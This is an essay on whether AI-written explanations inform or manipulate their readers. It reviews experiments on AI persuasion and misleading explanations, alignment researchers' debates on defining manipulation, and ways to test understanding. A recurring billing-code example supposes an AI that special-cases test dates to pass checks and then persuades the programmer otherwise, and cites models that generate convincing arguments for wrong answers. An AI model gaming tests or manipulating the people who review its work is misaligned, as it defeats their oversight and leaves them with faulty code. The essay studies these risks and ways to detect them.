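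An unplanned analysis suggests why the extra reliance brought no visible gain in accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Still, the unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence that explanations don't affect accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 70 percent of the time and explanations raise reliance by 5 percentage points on right and wrong predictions alike. Accuracy gains 3.5 points from the right predictions and loses 1.5 from the wrong ones, and the net gain of 2 points is probably too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

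GPT-4o was arguing for its own predictions, but in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had models argue for answers that the researchers knew to be wrong. They took 500 commonsense questions, picked the second-best answer to each, and told the model to convince an audience that it was "definitely correct". Online workers rated how convincing the answer was before and after reading the explanation, on a scale of 1, 3 or 5. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with explanations from GPT-4, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Anthropic's Claude, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with ChatGPT. All three increases were statistically significant. The workers also gave GPT-4's explanations an average of 4.68 for factual correctness.

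The size of the effect is hard to trust. The three starting averages are ratings of the same answers before anyone had read an explanation, yet they differ by up to 0.78, which is more than any of the explanations moved the ratings. The raters also agreed poorly with one another, and the wrong answers were only slightly worse than the right ones. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, the official answer was "control" and the supposedly wrong one was "trouble". The experiment shows that these models would readily argue for a wrong answer when told to, but it provides much less evidence about how far they could shift a belief that someone has good reason to hold.

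*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) compared trust in right answers that came with ordinary explanations and wrong answers that came with deliberately misleading ones. More than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in both. Most said they had judged by the explanation itself rather than the facts or their view of the AI. People were most vulnerable on harder tasks and in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business, and less vulnerable in mathematics and law. The people most affected were younger, had less formal education, or already trusted AI a great deal. Catching several misleading explanations gradually lowered people's trust, and a run of honest ones restored it.

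An explanation can also win people's agreement by fitting what they already care about. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026), 167 people made decisions in three tasks. The researchers inferred the criteria each person used and varied how closely the explanations matched them. In an objective task and a subjective one, people agreed with the AI's advice more often when the match was closer. In a high-stakes task, a closer match mainly improved people's reported experience and did not improve their decisions. Matching also reduced the differences between people in how easily the AI could sway them. If the programmer already suspected the leap-year rule, a message blaming that rule would be more likely to win agreement, whether or not it was true.

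### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

Fit seems to matter less in political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Tailoring messages to the listener and using larger models both mattered less than further training and prompting. Further training, sometimes explicitly for persuasion, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and prompting by as much as 27 percent. The researchers also fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. This pattern would follow from the selection argument, though the study tested political persuasion rather than an AI's explanations of its own work.

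*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments in which AI competed against human experts. It analyses nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. The models, as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had no special training but were prompted to persuade by giving information. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human.

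The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of them came back after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, and they still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

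The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. This is a correlation between a few group averages, so it can't show exactly what each claim contributed.

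Some of the models in these experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate, so greater persuasiveness did not always come with less accuracy. But the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones. Approval scores from these listeners would therefore have done little to favor true claims over false ones.

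When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, but it matters less when an AI explains a code change, because the programmer only has to stay convinced until she accepts it.

### When people explain to people

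Listeners do better when other people explain things to them in good faith. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) collected more than 6,900 spoken explanations of answers to 15 financial questions, such as whether actively managed investment funds earn more than passive ones after costs. People, not AI, gave the explanations, and a speaker was more likely to earn a bonus if the listener then answered correctly. Listeners first answered for themselves, then learned a speaker's answer, with or without the spoken explanation, and could change their own.

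Learning only the answer raised the share of correct responses from 55.4 to 59.5 percent. Hearing the explanation as well raised it from 55.2 to 62.7 percent. All of the additional benefit came from listeners who started out wrong. When they were given a correct answer, 42.8 percent switched to it without an explanation and 55.8 percent with one. Explanations made almost no difference when listeners who started out right were given a wrong answer, as 23.1 percent switched without an explanation and 22.9 percent with one.

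Right answers had an advantage partly because their explanations were better, and bad explanations didn't, on average, put people off wrong answers. Of the explanations that could have corrected a listener, 55.8 percent contained a sound argument, compared with 4.7 percent of those that could have misled one. The explanations of right answers were also richer, meaning more detailed, better organized and better suited to the question. Listeners were more likely to follow a rich explanation, and the difference in richness accounts for about 60 percent of the advantage right answers had.

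In this experiment, *ρ*, the correlation between truth and persuasiveness, was positive, partly because people who misunderstand a question struggle to give a detailed and orderly account of it. Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between richness and truth may weaken or even reverse when speakers gain by persuading, and note that conspiracy theories can be very rich. Language models weaken the link in another way, because they can write a detailed and orderly explanation of almost any answer. Ajwani's raters gave GPT-4's arguments for wrong answers an average of 4.85 out of 5 for fluency. This may be why GPT-4o's explanations made people rely more on its wrong predictions, whereas the human speakers' explanations did not make their wrong answers more convincing.

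### From these listeners to a working programmer

The programming task of Wen and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to the billing example. In it, ten people judged code that they could run. However, they were students, they had ten minutes for each program, and the model gave them no explanation. The results are some evidence of whether people can catch bad code, but they don't show whether an explanation would have helped them or misled them further.

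They do give the programmer a reason to be careful with her own check. Her test with 29 February 2032 works well against code that hard-codes the dates in the test suite. The students' tests were also new to the model, but it had been trained with a reward based on simple tests, and its wrong programs often passed the simple tests the students thought of. If developers trained the billing AI in a similar way, she would do better to try a case few people would think of, such as the customer whose payments follow a different calendar.

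Expertise probably helps, though the evidence is indirect. Fan and colleagues found more scepticism among highly educated participants. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was modestly smaller among people who knew a good deal about the issue (5.4 points) than among people who knew fairly little (7.0 points). But knowing about a policy is different from being able to run the code in question. Time may also limit an expert as much as anyone else. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them all, and an AI can describe a large code change just as densely.

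A direct test would be to train an explainer on experienced programmers' ratings, then have other programmers accept or reject code changes with known hidden faults, some with the explanations and some without. None of the experiments described here did this, and the result might differ between parts of an explanation. Programmers can check a claim about what the code does, so training on their ratings might make such claims more accurate, as it did for the reading model once the passages were restored. They usually can't check the AI's account of how it found the fix, just as the reward model couldn't check claims about a story it never saw.

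## Where does explaining end and manipulating begin?

In the experiments so far, people count as misled if they accept a wrong answer. Manipulation is harder to count, because people can be manipulated into a true belief or come away from an honest explanation with a false one. A developer who wants an AI to explain without manipulating needs a way to tell the two apart, and researchers disagree about whether a reliable one exists.

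### An explainer that cares

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, rejects the rule that an AI should have no preference about what its listener ends up believing or wanting. Under this rule, the AI gives her the relevant information and she makes up her own mind, which Byrnes thinks matches people's intuitions well. Byrnes, an alignment researcher, works on AGI with motivations loosely modelled on human ones. He thinks the most important job for such an AI will be to discover important truths, especially about making even more capable AIs safe, and to explain them to people. Some of these truths will be new and unintuitive, and he doubts that an AI could get them across without caring whether the listener understood. He would prefer something like "a disagreeable nerd" who wants people to understand, notices where they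 are confused, and keeps working out how to set them straight.

An AI that plans how to change someone's beliefs is optimizing those beliefs. What people want depends partly on what they believe, so the AI is also optimizing what that person will want. An AI that doesn't care what the person ends up believing will explain badly, but one that does care has the incentive to persuade that the rule against rewarding persuasion was supposed to remove.

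In the billing example, an indifferent AI might only list the lines it changed. An AI that cared would notice that the programmer had confused the invoice date with the due date, and would try new examples until she understood the difference. The same persistence would be just as useful to an AI that had special-cased the test dates and needed her to believe it hadn't.

As a middle way, a commenter under Byrnes's post suggests that the AI should try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but should not try to influence the conclusion they draw. If it found strong evidence that some AI was unsafe, it would make sure its listeners understood that evidence, but would leave them alone if they still dismissed it out of prejudice. This narrows the problem, but the AI is still trying to change what its listeners understand, and someone has to measure whether it has succeeded.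 The approach also doesn't protect listeners from an explainer that is sincerely wrong. As another commenter points out, a conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand his evidence, and he can't tell from the inside that he isn't a helpful explainer.

### Does manipulation have an exact definition?

Byrnes had hoped to find what John Wentworth calls a "True Name" for manipulation, a definition so exact that a powerful AI couldn't find loopholes in it. He now suspects that no such definition exists, or at least none that would help.

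One reason is how people think about manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the press to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. This treats a person's will as the start of a chain of causes. But Ahmed's deepest wishes have causes too, including his biology, his circumstances and what other people have told him. Byrnes argues that the better an AI can predict someone, the less sense it can make of the idea that some influences override that person's will and others don't.

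People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes points out that people who get good at steering others mostly use the skill freely and call it inspiration or leadership. He thinks an AI with a rule against manipulation and a strong goal of its own might do the same. It could gradually shift people's norms towards its goal while counting each step as helpful advice.

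Some commenters think he gives up too easily. One defines a central case of manipulation without mentioning free will: A tells H falsehoods or half-truths, H acts on them, and the result serves A's preferences instead of H's. This definition covers Bob and the button. It works less well when A changes H's preferences, because H then acts on her new preferences and gets what she wants. Byrnes's example is an AI that brainwashes someone into wanting as many paperclips as possible. She may pursue paperclips skilfully, and nothing in her later behaviour shows that the wish came from the AI.

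Wentworth argues in reply that a definition must exist, though he doesn't supply one and calls his argument "frustratingly non-constructive". He reasons that a general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones and passing these to other copies of the same problem-solver. A copy working on one subgoal could often do better by taking over a copy working on another. If the copies did this freely, the system could never finish anything complicated. He concludes that any powerful general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and he guesses that different systems would arrive at much the same method.

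Byrnes answers that human minds don't have separate modules of this kind. Someone drying a wool sweater before going out still remembers that he wants to look nice, so he doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth objects that people do lose sight of their larger aims, and Byrnes replies that they later notice the failure and learn from it. Another commenter thinks a puzzle remains even for a mind that does one thing at a time, because something limits how a person is willing to influence his future self. Someone who needs to buy food will consider setting a reminder, but not making himself vomit so that he'll be hungrier and buy more.

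Even if Wentworth is right, the solution may not work for explanations. The parts of one system serve a common goal, and a designer can protect them by limiting what they can change in one another, but an explanation is useful only if it changes the listener's mind. One commenter imagines that reasoning modules would patch their own weaknesses until only ordinary arguments could change their conclusions, but a programmer can't patch the weaknesses in her own reasoning.

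### Trying out criteria on hard cases

A rough criterion could still be useful if it gave the right answer in most cases. The simplest is honesty, but the prosecutor in the trial example never lied and still convicted as many innocent people as guilty ones. Stuart Armstrong, in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, adds that even an AI that tells the whole truth can manipulate people through the order in which it presents the facts. A listener can't treat omission and emphasis as warning signs either, because a well-meaning explainer who knows much more than she does must also simplify, leave things out and stress the points that will help her.

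A more ambitious criterion counts an AI's influence as counsel if it moves the listener towards what she would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions, and as manipulation if it moves her away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but has several doubts. Reflection might have no definite result, or might drive her mad. Many people might not reach true beliefs even after such reflection. An AI that served her imagined future conclusions might also resist what she asks for now. Byrnes also has no idea how to train an AI to have such an abstract goal.

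These doubts hardly matter for the billing program. With unlimited time, the programmer would try every date and find out whether the fix was real, so the criterion only requires the AI to move her towards the truth. It adds to that requirement where no such check exists, as with her values, but its result is least certain there.

The listener's actual approval in hindsight can't replace ideal reflection, because a brainwashed person is glad to have been brainwashed. One commenter describes, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that tries to avoid this problem. Before acting, the AI considers the many people the listener might become, depending on what it does, and checks whether most of them would approve. Suppose it could show her an advertisement so persuasive that she would want a world full of paperclips. The version of her who sees the advertisement approves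 of it, but the versions who don't see it learn what it would lead to and are horrified, so the AI doesn't show it. The commenter adds that the method needs a way to weigh the different versions, and recalls that at least one researcher who worked on it further came to think the sketch was insufficient.

Another criterion is the method of argument. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. He calls violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries symmetric because they work equally well for either side. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research that the company paid for. Alexander assumes that if the film-makers are equally good, the films will be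 equally convincing, whatever the facts are. By this criterion, an AI would be explaining if it used only methods that work better for true claims than for false ones.

This criterion can be measured without knowing the AI's motives. A method is asymmetric if it produces convincing messages more often for real fixes than for fake ones. But the result depends on who uses the method. The spoken explanations that Graeber and colleagues collected meet the criterion easily, while a language model could be just as detailed and orderly about a wrong answer.

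The criterion is also too strict when applied to each method separately. A vivid example or a clean diagram makes a false claim more convincing as well as a true one, so a ban on symmetric methods would ban much of good teaching. It makes more sense to ask whether the message as a whole would have been harder to write if the claim were false. Alexander also limits his claim to ideal conditions, which he says may never occur, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise. He thinks a debate has a chance of being productive only if people chose to take part, stick to one subject, and can stop to look up a fact without an audience pressing them to answer quickly. An AI that makes a new claim every 23 seconds leaves its listener no time to look anything up.

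A commenter under Byrnes's post proposes distinguishing manipulation from honest counsel by whether the conclusion depends on the listener. An AI that wants a world of pink ponies will tailor its arguments so that every listener ends up favouring pink ponies, even one who hates horses. An observer can therefore predict the conclusion without knowing anything about the listener. With honest counsel, different listeners would often reach different conclusions.

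This works for wishes but needs adjusting for facts, since everyone should end up believing that 2032 is a leap year. A factual explanation should depend on the facts. The programmer can't tell from one message whether it does, so she would have to compare messages about many changes, including some she already knew were bad.

### Does a teacher manipulate her student?

Armstrong concludes that explanation seems to differ from manipulation only in whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. He sees two difficulties with building this distinction into an AI. Understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for it is aiming at a particular state of the listener's mind. The usual idea of manipulation concerns the means someone uses, but this reward depends only on the result.

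A commenter replied that, by this account, a teacher who wants her student to understand is manipulating him. He also doubted that understanding was so hard to measure, since teachers seem to measure it. Armstrong answered that some groups, most prominently religious ones, regard secular education as indoctrination. He meant that people use some of their own values to judge where teaching ends and indoctrination begins, not that these groups were right. In his experience, greater understanding tends to come with a more individualist outlook and less respect for tradition. He welcomes this, but he can see why others object. The commenter thought that truth doesn't depend on anyone's values, so a neutral way of sharing it ought to be possible. Others responded that nobody can learn every truth, and people choose which ones to learn or teach based on what they care about.

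Each side is right about part of the problem. An exam can show whether a student can solve equations, but not whether the school chose the right subjects. People disagree much less about what a programmer should know when she judges a code change. Nearly everyone would include what the new code does on 29 February and which customers it affects. Armstrong's argument leaves out that a student usually knows what the teacher is trying to do to his mind, and often wants it too.

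Another participant, whose question had prompted the post, showed that a better understanding can still lead to a worse decision. In his example, with dollars added, a gambler believes that one slot machine pays $1 a play on average and another pays $2, so she plays the second. The machines actually pay 50 cents and about 67 cents, so she has made the right choice. Someone then shows her a long series of real results from the second machine only. She learns that it pays about 67 cents, still believes that the first pays $1, and switches to the first. The combined error in her two estimates has fallen from $1.83 to 50 cents, but she now wins about 17 cents less per play. The participant would call this manipulation if the person who showed her the results did it on purpose.

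An AI could do the same with two possible fixes for the leap-year bug. It could describe every real weakness of the better fix and say little about the weaknesses of its own. The programmer would still score well on a quiz about everything it had told her. A measure of understanding therefore has to cover whatever her decision depends on, including what the AI left out.

Armstrong finds no boundary between explanation and manipulation, but he sees a difference between explanation and extreme manipulation. Developers can ban some of the worst practices and try to give the AI values close to people's own, so that it has less reason to manipulate them.

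### The feeling of having understood

The easiest way to measure a listener's understanding is to ask whether she has understood, but this only measures whether she feels that she has. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use this feeling to decide when to stop thinking. Because they face far more information than they can examine, they keep thinking while they are confused and stop, at least for now, once things seem clear. Anyone who can artificially create a sense of clarity can therefore get them to stop before they find the flaw in an explanation.

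Real understanding makes it easier to sort new cases, see connections, come up with explanations and pass them on. A manipulator wants to create the feeling of this ease, and Nguyen points out that this is easier for someone who doesn't also have to be accurate. A conspiracy theory gives its believers a ready explanation for every event. A ranking that reduces each country's quality of life to one number can also feel clearer than it should. Nguyen doesn't blame laziness or bad character when people stop at a feeling of clarity, because people with limited time need some rule for when to stop looking. If the programmer rates a message as soon as it starts to feel clear, her ratings will favour messages that make her stop looking.

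Experiments suggest that people overestimate how well they understand things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original procedure, in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate on a 7-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and later researchers found it in experts as well as novices.

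Both ratings are self-reports, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much anyone understood. But it suggests that people discover gaps in their understanding when they have to explain something themselves, which someone who only reads an AI's explanation never has to do.

Part of the illusion may come from confusing knowledge of what something does, or how to use it, with knowledge of how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone. Knowing how to use a device can feel like knowing how its parts produce the result. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes how people learning from videos can similarly mistake understanding what happens for understanding the mechanism behind it. The programmer knows what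 a due-date function is for, so she may feel that she knows how the AI's new version works.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that AI will make illusions of understanding more common. People may feel they know whatever they could easily ask an AI, and they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust the source. This prediction is plausible, but it doesn't come from an experiment.

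The philosopher J. D. Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling and judge an explanation by whether it makes good predictions. Nguyen thinks this may suit science, where communities can work on a question for generations, but not people who have to make quick decisions every day. The programmer, who has an afternoon, is somewhere in between. She can decide what to check before she opens the message, so that the message can't determine when she stops checking and accepts the change.

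### Rules that don't need a definition

The programmer can use several other rules without defining manipulation. One comes from a commenter on Armstrong's post, who borrowed the computer security principle that allowing only what is on an approved list is usually safer than blocking what is on a forbidden one. He was more hopeful about describing what an explanation is than about listing every improper way to influence someone. The programmer could require a fixed set of contents, such as the changed lines, every test the AI ran with its result, the alternatives it rejected, and the known weaknesses of each. She would refuse everything else, including reassurance. This makes one-sided accounts harder to write, although the AI still chooses the words. Armstrong thought that explanation could be defined, but was not confident that anyone could define explanation with no manipulation in it.

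She can also insist that the AI be open about any attempt to influence her. A commenter under Byrnes's post considers an AI that is helping to write the rules for its successors and thinks one rule is a mistake. It should leave a note explaining its concern, rather than frame the discussion so that people drift towards a different rule. In the billing example, an AI that thinks the programmer is testing the wrong thing should tell her so instead of steering her with a well-chosen example.

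Another commenter would instruct the AI to point out anything in its behaviour that she might consider manipulative, so that she can object. Someone else replied that an AI with its own agenda might influence her not to ask, or might choose tactics that it could truthfully describe in harmless terms. The instruction is therefore most useful with an AI that is already inclined to follow it.

### Protecting beliefs and protecting wishes

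Most of these rules protect the programmer's beliefs about the code. One commenter proposes treating beliefs and preferences differently. Under this proposal, an AI may change someone's plans to any extent by honestly reporting what it expects to happen, but it should get her explicit consent before trying to change her preferences. Honesty alone is too weak a standard even for beliefs, as the slot machine example shows, but there is a good reason for the distinction.

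Whether a belief about code is true doesn't depend on the listener, and there is also a standard for how she should combine evidence. Suppose one independent finding doubles her odds that a fix is real and another cuts them to a third. She should end up at two thirds of her starting odds whichever finding she hears first. If the order changes her conclusion, she has made a mistake that someone can show her.

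Values have no agreed standard of this kind. The commenter who described the Alignment Research Center's proposal imagines experiences that change how much a person cares about cats compared with dogs, with each experience counting for half as much as the one before. With ten experiences, five on each side, the first shifts the balance by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. If the five that favour cats come first, the person ends up 0.94 points on the side of cats, and if the five that favour dogs come first, she ends up 0.94 points on the side of dogs. She has had all ten experiences both times, and no one could show her that either result is a mistake. Averaging over every possible order, in the spirit of the proposal, would leave her where she began, but only because the example gives each side the same number of experiences with the same strength.

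Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has suggested a blunter solution: penalizing the AI for any change in a person's values from what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what a person is trying to do. Harms replied that he meant only what she ultimately cares about, not her plans. The AI could tell her that a shop had closed, but it should not change how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection, though he still had no way to train this distinction into the kind of AI he works on.

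In the billing example, too, an explanation can change what the programmer wants. Suppose the AI truthfully reports that supporting the one customer with a different calendar would take 300 more lines of code. The programmer decides the customer can adapt, which makes the AI's job much easier. The report could be good advice, or it could be user maximization, in which the AI gets her to ask for less. Testing the code can't show which it was, because she has changed what counts as correct.

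She can protect herself fairly easily by writing down the requirements before she reads the explanation, and treating any wish to relax one as a separate decision to discuss with a colleague. Keeping the original list also helps her notice the slow changes that Byrnes fears, where each step looks reasonable but the overall change does not. The drawback is that she also has to wait before acting on good reasons to change her mind. That delay matters little for a billing program, but it would matter much more if people wanted an AI's help in working out what to value. Harms concedes that his penalty would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

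## Can understanding be tested rather than rated?

An understanding test could score the AI's message without counting how clear the programmer found it. After she reads the message, a colleague would ask her questions with known answers and score the message by how many she gets right. A persuasive falsehood would tend to lower the score, because she would believe it and answer incorrectly.

### Measuring the gain

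She would get some of the questions right without any explanation, so the natural measure is the gain:

gain = accuracy on new questions with the explanation − accuracy without it.

In the billing example, the questions could be invoice dates that appear in neither the test suite nor the AI's message. The programmer predicts the due date the new code will return for each one, and her colleague runs the code to check her predictions. Suppose that 15 of 20 dates are ordinary ones, which the code has always handled correctly, and the other 5 fall close to 29 February in various leap years. Before she reads the message, she gets the 15 ordinary dates right. She has to guess whether the code handles the other 5 properly, and is right about 2 of them. Her starting accuracy is 17 out of 20, or 85 percent.

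| What the code does | What the AI reports | Her accuracy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies a corrected rule | A corrected rule | 20 of 20 | +15 points |
| Recognizes the tests' dates | A corrected rule | 15 of 20 | −10 points |
| Recognizes the tests' dates | Code that recognizes the tests' dates | 20 of 20 | +15 points |

The false report loses marks even if she would have rated it highly. The gain in the last row shows that she understands the code, which she needs to do to reject it. But if the colleague had asked only about ordinary dates, she would have scored full marks before and after in all three cases, so every gain would have been 0.

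### Predicting an AI's other answers

The same test works on an AI's own behaviour. Simulatability is how well someone who has an explanation can predict the AI's outputs on new inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested it with variations on a question whose answer the AI had explained, and called this counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. This explanation was factually sound, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, when in fact GPT-4 said it isn't.

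For each explanation of an answer to a yes-or-no question, language models wrote ten related questions. Annotators judged that the explanations implied an answer to a little under 60 percent of these questions overall, and the researchers dropped the rest. They defined precision as the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the answer that the annotators had inferred. They defined generality as 1 minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation scores higher if it implies answers to more varied questions.

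Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made little difference. The test could detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83 to 38 percent when the models had to argue for answers they had not chosen.

However, precision doesn't measure how much the explanations improved predictions, because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered about 76 percent of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, someone who knew the right answers and assumed the model did too might have predicted its answers almost as well without the explanations.

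Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included the missing baseline by asking 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance with about 700 questions. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, though some of that increase may come from seeing each question twice. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but they call the improvement modest and uneven.

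The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that also applies to the new question. One volunteer had read that certain programs offer free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Another had read a comparison between mail carriers and people with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite the second case as an example of a plausible detail distracting people without determining the model's answer.

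The gain also depended on the type of follow-up question. It was 6 points when the follow-up added background facts, and between −2 and 1 when a language model had written it freely. Some follow-ups changed an assumption in the original question, such as by replacing the king of France with a president. Even with an explanation, people correctly predicted only 40 percent of GPT-4's answers to these, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

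Language models that took the same test gained far more than people did, by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since the models could decline to guess. But on the questions that people also answered, which had two possible answers, a model's prediction matched the human one only about 60 percent of the time. A developer who used a language model as a cheap substitute for the listener could end up with explanations that help language models but do little for people.

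### When the explanation gives away the answer

Listeners can also score well because the explanation contains the answer. If the AI tells the programmer that the code returns 30 March for an invoice of 29 February 2032, she can repeat this without knowing the rule. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised a correction for this. They used multiple-choice commonsense questions and tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

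A language model played the listener and predicted each answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone was enough, it counted as leaking. The researchers worked out the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then gave the two groups equal weight:

corrected gain = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among the others).

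Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the listener's accuracy by 40 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The plain average gain is 35 points. The corrected gain is 15 points because it weights both groups equally.

The correction can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, the listener predicted 92.3 percent of one model's answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1 percent of people's answers when given human-written ones. After the correction, the gain was 14.7 points for the human explanations and −1.3 for the model's, which is indistinguishable from zero. Leaking is not a fault in itself, since people normally mention the answer when they explain it, and about 85 percent of the human explanations leaked too.

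Asking about new inputs, as in the billing test, removes the simplest kind of leak. Another way to prevent leaks is to take the explanation away before the test. Danish Pruthi and colleagues proposed scoring explanations by how much they help a student model learn to imitate a teacher model. The student has the explanations while it learns but not when it is tested, so the score depends on what it has learned. A student model can also take thousands of tests, far more than any programmer would, but it may learn from patterns that mean nothing to a person.

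Hase and colleagues then trained explainers on a score of this kind, rewarding them for helping the simulated listener and penalizing them for leaking. In one setting, the share of explanations that leaked fell from about 86 to 75 percent. But with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in the corrected gain was statistically significant. They also warned that an explainer and a listener trained together may start to use language in ways that people don't share. Even before this training, people were better at predicting people's answers, and models at predicting models' answers, by about 13 points on average.

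### Do people prefer the explanations that help them?

Approval scores may not be a good substitute for expensive tests of how much explanations teach people. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, and found a correlation of 0.012 between plausibility and precision. Noisy ratings can't fully account for this, because the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388. Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval might not make explanations more precise.

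Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings from online workers and found no clear relationship between the ratings and the corrected gain. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. An explainer trained on those ratings would therefore learn to restate its answer, which the listener already has.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues titled a 2020 paper *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. That warning covers both ratings, which are subjective measures, and simulatability tests, which are proxy tasks because predicting an AI's output stands in for the decision the person really has to make. The programmer could predict the new code's output for every date and still wrongly accept it because she had forgotten that one customer's contract uses a different calendar.

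### Scoring the decision itself

A more direct test is whether people make better decisions. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, tried this with Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear a question one word at a time and try to answer before their opponents. An AI showed each player its best guess. It could also show other likely answers, similar past questions, highlighted key words, or a signal that it was time to answer. A second program chose which of these aids to show for each question, and it learned from how well the player then did rather than from ratings. A correct answer halfway through a question was worth 0.3 points, and one at the end only 0.05.

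Twenty trivia enthusiasts played 144 questions in a live tournament, and twenty online workers played 60 questions each on their own. Both groups did best when the selector chose the aids. With those aids, the enthusiasts beat the AI playing alone, and the online workers roughly equalled it. However, the online workers did only slightly better with chosen aids than with every aid shown all the time, and each condition had few players. For about the first 60 questions, the selector tended to show the list of other likely answers, which may be the easiest aid to understand. Later, it tended to highlight words in the question. An explainer scored on people's first few decisions might therefore never learn which explanations help them after some practice.

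Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, also built a program that learns which explanations to show each person, but it learns from whether the person adopts the AI's recommendation. They argue that a changed decision is better evidence of a useful explanation than a rating is. They also want the explanations to expose the AI's mistakes, and they limit the program to standard explanation methods to reduce the risk of manipulation, but the objective counts only agreement with the AI.

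Suppose the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. One style of explanation persuades people to accept all 100 recommendations, so they are right 80 times. Another style helps them spot all 20 mistakes, so they agree with the AI only 80 times but are right 100 times if they choose correctly in the other 20 cases. A program scored on agreement learns the first style. Scoring it on correct decisions teaches it the second, but requires someone to know which decisions were correct.

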